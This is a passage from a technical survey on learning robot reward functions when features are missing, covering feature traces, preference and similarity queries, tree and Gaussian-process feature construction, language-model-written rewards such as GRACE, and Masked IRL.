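| Expert, real arm | Every feature | More accurate overall |
| Novices, simulation | One missing feature | More accurate |
| Novices, simulation | Every feature | No significant difference |

Errors in several features seem to add up when the robot starts with no reliable features. Bobu and colleagues think the simulator contributed to the problem and expect better results with a real arm, but they did not test this.

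### When the feature doesn't fall steadily

The loss treats the order of each pair as probable rather than certain, so it tolerates some mistakes. Suppose a trace has 31 evenly spaced states and the person starts five steps before the peak, so the feature rises for five steps and then falls for 25. Only 25 of the 465 ordered pairs are in the wrong order, but the learner also wrongly treats the starting state as having one of the highest feature values.

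A worse failure occurs if the person drives the delivery robot from one playground gate to another, because closeness falls until halfway and then rises again. Of the 465 pairs, 225 are in the wrong order and 15 should be equal. The learner also assumes that closeness is lowest at the end of the trace, but the trace ends at a gate, where closeness is high.

The person could avoid this by ending the trace partway down the feature's range. If the lowest point on that street is still fairly close to both playgrounds, the person can say that the trace ends at, for example, 30% of the range. FERL then trains the network to place that state 30% of the way up from the lowest value. Traces can also start partway down the range. Bobu and colleagues used such percentages for some traces of the two-object feature, including those that started between the objects, where the feature is only partly high.

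Giving percentages requires some of the numerical judgement that traces were meant to avoid. Bobu and colleagues also expect people to have trouble teaching constraints, which switch abruptly between allowed and forbidden, and abstract features such as comfort. A person may care about comfort but not know where to put the robot to demonstrate a high level of it or none.

### When a trace teaches two features at once

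Another feature can decrease steadily along a trace together with the intended one. Suppose the playground is surrounded by grass, so every trace that leaves the playground also leaves the grass. The network may then learn the sum of the two features. If the true penalties are 2 for passing a playground and 0.5 per unit of grass, no single weight on the sum can produce both penalties.

If grass is already on the list, the robot can in principle correct the mixture with a penalty of 2 on the sum and −1.5 on grass, which gives the right total for each. But the known-sign assumption forbids a negative penalty on grass, and FERL's update after a lesson wouldn't produce one, because it changes only the new weight. If that weight reaches 2 while the old penalty on grass stays at 0.5, the robot will penalize each unit of grass by 2.5. Choosing among the four routes with no playground nearby, it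 then takes A, which has a true penalty of 6, instead of C, which has a true penalty of 4.5.

Varied traces can prevent this. If some leave the playground along a paved path and others move from paving onto grass, only closeness to the playground falls every time. But the person has to realise that grass might be confusing the robot, which is hard without seeing what the network has learned.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends FERL with traces in which the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays fixed. For example, the person could slide the laptop away from the arm. The arm's height and angle don't change, so they can't explain the change in the feature. This should remove one common source of mixtures, though sliding the laptop away from the arm may also bring it closer to a person. People also can't use these traces to teach features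 that depend only on the robot's own motion, such as the angle of a cup in its hand.

### Which feature to teach first

A person may know several features that the robot lacks but have time to teach only a few. Haug and colleagues propose teaching the one that most reduces teaching risk, their measure of how much of the true reward the robot's features can't represent. The teacher chooses from a fixed set, which might represent the sensors available to install. Without this restriction, the teacher could provide the true reward as a feature and reduce the risk to zero in one step.

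After the teacher adds a feature, the learner receives demonstrations and tries to match the teacher on every feature it can now observe. The teacher then chooses another feature. Suppose the delivery robot records only minutes, and the true penalties are 1 per minute, 0.5 per unit of grass and 2 for a playground. The teaching risk is 0.90. Adding grass would lower it to 0.87 and adding the playground would lower it to 0.22, so the teacher adds the playground first.

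The rule of minimising teaching risk made sensible choices on small simulated maps with a few very good and a few very bad areas. In most of 100 runs, the first feature it selected marked one of these areas. Haug and colleagues then compared three rules on 100 random maps, each with 100 true features and 70 randomly generated ones that the teacher could choose from. Minimising teaching risk did better than choosing features at random, but slightly worse than simulating the learner with each possible feature and choosing the one with the best result. However, the simulations took far longer and required knowledge of the learner's algorithm.

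Calculating teaching risk takes less information about the learner, but the teacher must still know the true reward weights and what the learner can see. The calculation also leaves out where the robot will operate. Even if no route passes a playground, a teacher following the rule would start with the playground, although knowing about grass would help more. A person could apply the idea informally by starting with the feature whose absence would hurt the robot's performance most on the routes it will use.

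### Learning a feature from comparisons

A person who can't name the missing quantity may still be able to say which of two behaviours they prefer. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) used such answers to learn an extra feature for a simulated car. The car's reward already had four hand-designed features, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. A small neural network computed a fifth from the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from another car. Training adjusted the network and the reward weights together so that the preferred trajectory in each pair scored higher.

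Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, of which 70 trained the network and 30 helped select the best training runs. All 15 then answered the same 75 test questions. The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-designed features already predicted best.

With only the hand-designed features, the best trajectories were almost identical for nearly every driver, but adding the extra feature made them vary. However, the one driver whose predictions had not improved was also the only one whose new trajectory was unsafe. That is a reason to check each learned feature before using it, even if the average result is good.

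For one driver whom the researchers examined closely, the network's new feature combined heading, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, all of which were already on the designers' list. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from describing the same quantities with more flexible functions, so the results don't show that the network found something the designers had forgotten. The source of the improvement makes little difference for prediction, but a designer can't attach a simple meaning to the new feature's weight.

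The network's inputs also limited what it could learn. They included the distance to the other car but not whether that car was ahead or behind, so the network scored both positions equally. When Katz and colleagues added an input that distinguished them, the network learned this driver's preference for being in front.

Questions chosen for information gain could be absurd, such as a choice between crashing repeatedly and driving backwards off the road. Katz and colleagues instead showed people trajectories that were each optimal under a different set of weights. These questions were also limited, because the weights covered only the hand-designed features. A quantity missing from those features would differ between the options only by accident.

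### Asking which behaviours are alike

A preference depends on the task. Someone may want a full cup far from the laptop and an empty one close to it, although distance from the laptop matters in both cases. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore ask people which two of three trajectories are most similar. The person doesn't have to name a feature or say whether more of it is good.

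The learner gives each trajectory a short list of numbers and measures the squared distance d between lists. If the person says that P and Q are alike and N is different, the loss is

max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0) + max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α, 0).

The loss is zero when P and Q are closer to each other than either is to N, by at least the margin α. For example, a person who cares about minutes and grass would say that routes C and D are more alike than either is to A. If the learner's feature list contains only minutes, D is one minute from both C and A, so the loss is 1 when α = 1. Adding grass reduces the loss to zero, because the squared distance is 2 between C and D and 5 from each of them to A. The person's answer shows that something besides minutes matters, but not whether the person likes grass.

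In simulations with four true features, the researchers asked between 100 and 1,000 similarity questions and then tested whether the learned list helped predict new preferences. With 1,000 questions, the list did better than lists learned from the same number of preference questions or without human input. With only 100 questions about a robot arm, it gave no advantage.

Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm, in a task where only two features mattered. The list learned from all their answers predicted those features about twice as well as the output of an untrained network. It also predicted preferences better, including those of people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Participants found it hard to judge three-dimensional paths on a flat screen, and some struggled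 when one pair matched on height and another on distance from the laptop.

Similarity answers also can't separate the features into individual numbers, because rotating all the lists together leaves every distance unchanged. One number may therefore mix height with distance from the laptop. A linear reward can still use the mixture if its weights can be positive or negative, but the designer no longer knows which signs to assume. Bobu and colleagues saw a slight hint of this mixing in their predictions, which were somewhat better for the six participants whose assigned preferences involved both features.

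### What each kind of input demands

The methods put different demands on the person. The amounts below come from the user studies.

| Input | What the person must be able to do | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| Feature trace | Recognise the quantity and show where it is high and low | 10 traces per feature |
| Preference question | Say which of two behaviours is better | 100 answers, plus 75 for testing |
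| Similarity question | Say which two of three behaviours are alike | 100 answers, pooled across 10 people |

A trace provides the most information for each action, but the person has to know what they are teaching and be able to reach the feature's extremes safely. Teaching a car about cyclists, for example, could mean starting from a collision, so some features need a simulator or a harmless substitute. Comparisons avoid the danger if the person can judge recordings or simulations. Answers about similarity can be used for many people with different preferences.

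Someone who can name the quantity but can't show it may find it easier to use words. Basu and colleagues asked people which listed feature mattered most to a choice, but people can't pick a missing feature from a list unless they can add their own. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people change the feature set through a series of corrections in ordinary language. The robot must still work out how to measure the quantity they name. For example, "too close to the playground" doesn't specify whether to measure the distance to the gate or the fence.

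In the studies of traces and similarity questions, participants were told which features mattered, so the results don't show how well people can identify a missing feature themselves when a robot does something they dislike.

The robot also needs a way to reject a badly taught feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest checking whether the enlarged list explains the original correction, or showing the person the resulting behaviour. The first check would miss the mixture of playground and grass, because the mixture explains the person's choice of A if only A avoids the playground. Showing the person the robot's route on a map without a playground would reveal the error, because the robot would still take A when C was better.

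## Building features by algorithm or language model

A person can teach a robot a feature only if they recognise what is missing and have time to demonstrate it. An algorithm can instead build features by combining simpler measurements, or a language model can propose them. Some constraint must still rule out most reward functions, or the reward will be as ambiguous as one with a separate value for each state.

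### Combining simple components

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) starts from a long list of simple components and alternates two steps. The first finds a reward that fits the demonstrations and stays close to what the current features can express. The second fits a regression tree to that reward. The tree sorts states into groups using yes-or-no tests on the components, and each group becomes a new feature, equal to 1 for states in the group and 0 for the rest. If the tree tests whether the robot is on grass and then whether the ground is wet, one of its features is "on wet grass".

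Ten yes-or-no components allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such combinations, because a combination can require each component to be true, require it to be false or ignore it. The demonstrations could never determine that many weights, so the method works only if a small tree is enough.

In 2011, Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the tree with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. They choose a set of points, usually the component values of the demonstrated states, and treat the rewards u at those points as unknowns. The similarity of two states x and x' is

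k(x, x') = b · exp(−½ Σ λ_i (x_i − x'_i)²),

where b sets the overall scale and λ_i measures the relevance of component i. Suppose two road positions differ only by 2 units in their distance from a parked car. If that distance has λ = 1, their similarity is 0.14b. If λ = 0, it is b, the maximum, and the two positions must have the same reward.

The reward of any other state is a weighted sum of its similarities to the chosen points. For any fixed λ, the reward is still linear, but its features are "close to demonstrated state 1", "close to demonstrated state 2" and so on. The learner adjusts u, b and every λ together to make the demonstrations probable under the maximum entropy model and the rewards probable under the Gaussian process.

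The all-zero reward is a problem here too. As the relevances shrink, the chosen points become indistinguishable, and the Gaussian process score can grow without limit if the rewards also shrink towards zero. Levine and colleagues prevent this by assuming some noise in the positions of the points and penalising settings under which one point's reward determines another's.

The researchers tested the Gaussian process method on demonstrations by a person who drove fast but slowed down near police cars. It correctly learned a penalty for speeding near police, but neither the tree method nor maximum entropy captured this relationship accurately. In a grid of coloured objects, its performance also dropped less than that of the older methods as the researchers added irrelevant colours.

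The driving components included the distance to the nearest car of each type. If the designer had recorded distances without the type of car, no tree or Gaussian process could have distinguished a police car from any other car.

### Rewards written as code

A language model can write the components as well as combine them. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), it writes the whole reward as a Python function of the state. The search for this function has three phases.

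1. Show the model some demonstrations and ask for an initial set of reward functions.
2. Pick a function, favouring those that fit well, and show the model its code along with states it scored badly. Ask for a corrected version, keep the best functions and repeat.
3. Train an agent on the best function, add the agent's own trajectories to the examples of undemonstrated behaviour, and return to the second phase.

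The measure of fit comes from an earlier neural method, AIRL. For a reward r, let

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the agent's probability of the action taken. The fit is the average of log D over the demonstrator's states plus the average of log(1 − D) over the others. When π(a|s) is 0.25, a reward of 2 gives D = 0.97 and a reward of −2 gives D = 0.35, so the fit improves when demonstrated states score high and other states score low.

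Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with written instructions. They compared it with GAIL, which trains a neural network to recognise the demonstrator's states, and with an agent that received the true reward, which was given only on success. The table shows success rates after training.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
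|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door described by its location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Move two balls to each other's rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multi-task version | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE can beat the true reward because its code also gives partial credit for progress. The comparison with GAIL is less even than it looks from the number of demonstrations, because GAIL's network took images as input, while GRACE's code read a grid that already listed each object's type, colour and condition. GRACE only had to combine components that the puzzles' designers had supplied.

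The advantage disappeared when the state was a long list of unlabelled numbers. On Humanoid, a simulated walking task, GRACE's average return was 5,809 or 5,921, depending on the language model, while GAIL reached 6,521 with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to reason about arrays this long.

GRACE can also leave features out. In the two-door task, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the doors opened. In the two-ball task, it sometimes rewarded picking up the balls and dropping them anywhere. Both rewards fit the demonstrations, since a demonstrator who opens the doors in the right order also opens both doors. Sapora and colleagues say that one example of the wrong order would fix the first error. The third phase can produce such examples automatically if the agent opens the doors in the wrong order and the state contains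 enough information to detect the mistake. Sapora and colleagues used this phase for the walking tasks but not for BabyAI.

A person can also look for gaps in a reward by reading its code. One reward, for setting a timer on an Android phone, gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for correct leading digits and 100 for the right time, whether or not the timer is running. Someone who wanted the timer to start could see that the code doesn't require it.

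But readers have to check the arithmetic too. In the published reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the comments describe a bonus for negative values of the first state variable. The code adds 2 × min(0, x), which is negative when x is negative, and subtracts 2 × max(0, x). The sum is −2|x|, a penalty for any departure from zero. The agents trained with GRACE still performed close to the one trained on the true reward, so good performance doesn't show that the comments explain the code correctly.

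### Using language to rule components out

A language model can narrow down what the reward depends on instead of writing the reward itself. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot's task is to hand over a mug, and the state has 19 numbers, which give the position and orientation of its hand and the positions of the person, laptop and table. GPT-4o marks which of these numbers matter for the instruction, producing a list of ones and zeros called a mask.

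The reward is a neural network that receives the state and the instruction. Training uses the maximum entropy objective plus a masking loss. To compute this loss, the learner adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each state component marked irrelevant, one at a time, and penalises any change in the reward.

For a linear reward, noise of size ε in component j changes the reward by |w_j|ε, which averages |w_j|/2. The masking loss would therefore penalise the absolute size of only those weights that the language model labels irrelevant. Strong evidence from the demonstrations could still outweigh the penalty.

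This tolerance matters because the masks contain mistakes. Hwang and colleagues also tried setting the irrelevant components to zero, which worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, while the masking loss worked with both. In simulations with 242 possible preferences over five features, a network that received the instruction without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

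Instructions can be ambiguous too. If a person only says "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and proposes possible meanings. These included the right one 76.4% of the time.

| Instruction | Share of marked components that matter | Share of components that matter and are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
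| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Clarification removed many irrelevant components but also a few relevant ones. Losing a relevant component is worse for a reward learner than keeping an irrelevant one, because it pushes the weight of something the person cares about towards zero.

With real demonstrations from two experts on a robot arm, GPT-4o's masks reduced the loss from choosing the wrong trajectory by 44.8% compared with using the instruction alone, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%. However, masks can only remove components, so the instruction "Stay away from the cat" can't add the cat's position if the 19 numbers don't include it.

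### Designing a linear reward in stages

Two frameworks from 2026 keep the weighted sum of features and try to improve how people choose the features. Shi and Knox, whose causal graph for removing redundant terms was described earlier, have the designer list everything the task should achieve and ask why each item matters, until only fundamental objectives remain. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". Each fundamental objective then needs at least one measurable quantity, such as trip duration in seconds.

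The process stops when the designer decides that the fundamental objectives "satisfactorily cover" the task. The measurements can also introduce gaps. Shi and Knox suggest measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, but a slow collision with a pedestrian would produce little of either.

Next, the algorithm uses the causal graph to find a minimal list that covers everything the designer cares about, but it guarantees a complete list only if the graph is complete. In the earlier example, it could drop battery use because travel time and slope covered it. If cold weather also drains the battery but isn't on the graph, dropping battery use removes the only listed feature that would have reflected the cold. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so they don't show how often designers make such mistakes.

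*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses language models for the first stage. One model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Following a fixed script, they propose objectives, discard any that can't be measured from the available observations, and write a Python function for each of the rest. They also guess the range of each feature's total over a trajectory.

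The second stage draws imagined trajectories, which are lists of feature totals within those ranges. It shows a person pairs that differ in at most two features, choosing those whose answers are most uncertain, and fits the weights to the answers. The robot doesn't have to act, which helps when trials are dangerous or slow. Imagined trajectories can also separate features that always vary together in reality. For example, a person can compare one ring of the doorbell with three, even though every actual route has one.

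Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. They ranked 500 trajectories by the learned and true rewards and measured the agreement, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. As a baseline, they asked a language model to write the whole reward from a realistic description of the objectives. On the two insulin rewards, the baseline scored 0.27 and 0.79, while the method scored 0.85 and 0.89 when a language model answered its comparison questions using the same descriptions. The method did worse than the baseline on one of the traffic rewards. Language models seem better at judging specific trade-offs than at writing down weights, though the method needs many more queries than the baseline.

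No people answered the questions. The other experiments simulated answers from the true reward. The method used 1,000 noiseless or 2,000 noisy answers, compared with 100 from each participant in the studies of learned features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to reason about trajectories that could never happen.

More importantly, these questions can't reveal a missing feature. If the list contains only minutes and grass, a person choosing between (4, 1) and (6, 0) can't tell whether either route passes a playground. The simulated answers had the same limit, because the researchers first translated the true reward into a function of the generated features. The researchers could detect gaps only by comparing the final ranking with the true one, which a designer doesn't have.

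One result suggests such a gap. The two pandemic rewards differ only in that the first penalizes tightening restrictions when infections are very low. With noisy simulated answers, the method scored 0.73 on the reward with this penalty and 0.94 on the one without it. The generated features may have captured the common concerns about health and restrictions better than this more specific political one.

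### Learning without a feature list

Mehta and Losey, who showed how extra feedback can mislead a learner with a missing feature, let a neural network compute the reward directly from the state. They replace the feature list with an assumption about people: the path a person shows is better than slightly altered versions of it. For each demonstration ξ, the learner generates smooth random variations ξ' and trains the network to minimise

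−log [exp R(ξ) / (exp R(ξ) + exp R(ξ'))].

The loss is the one FERL uses to learn features from traces, applied to whole paths instead of single states. A physical correction must likewise receive a higher reward than both the robot's original motion and variations of the correction. When a person ranks several trajectories, the network compares the ranked pairs directly. Three separately trained networks supply the final reward, and the robot can ask about pairs on which the networks disagree.

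In a first test, 15 simulated people taught a robot arm to carry a cup close to a table or keep it away from a laptop. Each gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. A Bayesian learner that knew all the relevant features did about as well as the network (p = 0.548). This is encouraging for the network, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

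The three-task simulation described earlier, in which a linear learner lacked a feature, also included FERL.

| Features supplied | FERL compared with the network after 20 inputs |
|---|---|
| All | Better on the laptop and cup tasks, similar on the table task |
| All but one | Worse on all three tasks |
| None | Worse on all three tasks |

FERL performed worse in the last two cases even though it received ten extra traces for every missing feature. Bobu and colleagues found that FERL outperformed a neural network, possibly because their network learned only from complete demonstrations. Mehta and Losey's network also learned from corrections, which show what was wrong with a particular motion. The quality of the simulated traces may also have contributed to the different results.

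Fifteen real people then taught the arm one of three tasks, with six inputs for each method. The network did significantly better than two other methods without predefined features on every task, and better than a third on one task. The study didn't include a learner with hand-designed features, so the only evidence comparing the network with such a learner comes from simulated people.

Even with this approach, the designer still has to choose what to measure. The network could learn to avoid the laptop only because its input included the laptop's position.

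### The cost of a longer list

A longer list makes a missing feature less likely but leaves more weights to learn from the data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured this effect by skipping the first stage and using every raw observation as a feature. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. The researchers attribute this to the learner using its questions on irrelevant observations, whose weights were uncertain but unimportant.

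An unnecessary feature is easier to correct than a missing one, because more varied data can settle the weights only of features that are already listed. This favours keeping doubtful features and penalising their weights, as the masking loss does, over deleting them. The penalty has to be mild enough that demonstrations from a person with unusual tastes can overcome it.

Language models can produce long lists of features quickly, but they don't provide an independent check. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used Gemini 3 as the stakeholder, as the facilitator, and to answer questions from the written descriptions. If the model misses a concern as the stakeholder, it may well miss it in the other roles. It is most likely to miss what an ordinary person wouldn't mention, as is the language model filter that Merker and colleagues use to decide which features are worth asking about. A designer who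 asks the model to review a list may share many of its assumptions.

A better check is to show a person two real trajectories with the same total for every listed feature. For example, two routes might both take 4 minutes and cross 1 unit of grass, but only one passes a playground. The two routes get the same score under any weights, so if the person consistently prefers one, the reward must depend on something outside the feature span. The test can work even if neither the designer nor the language model proposed a playground feature, as long as the pairs shown happen to differ in what matters to the person.
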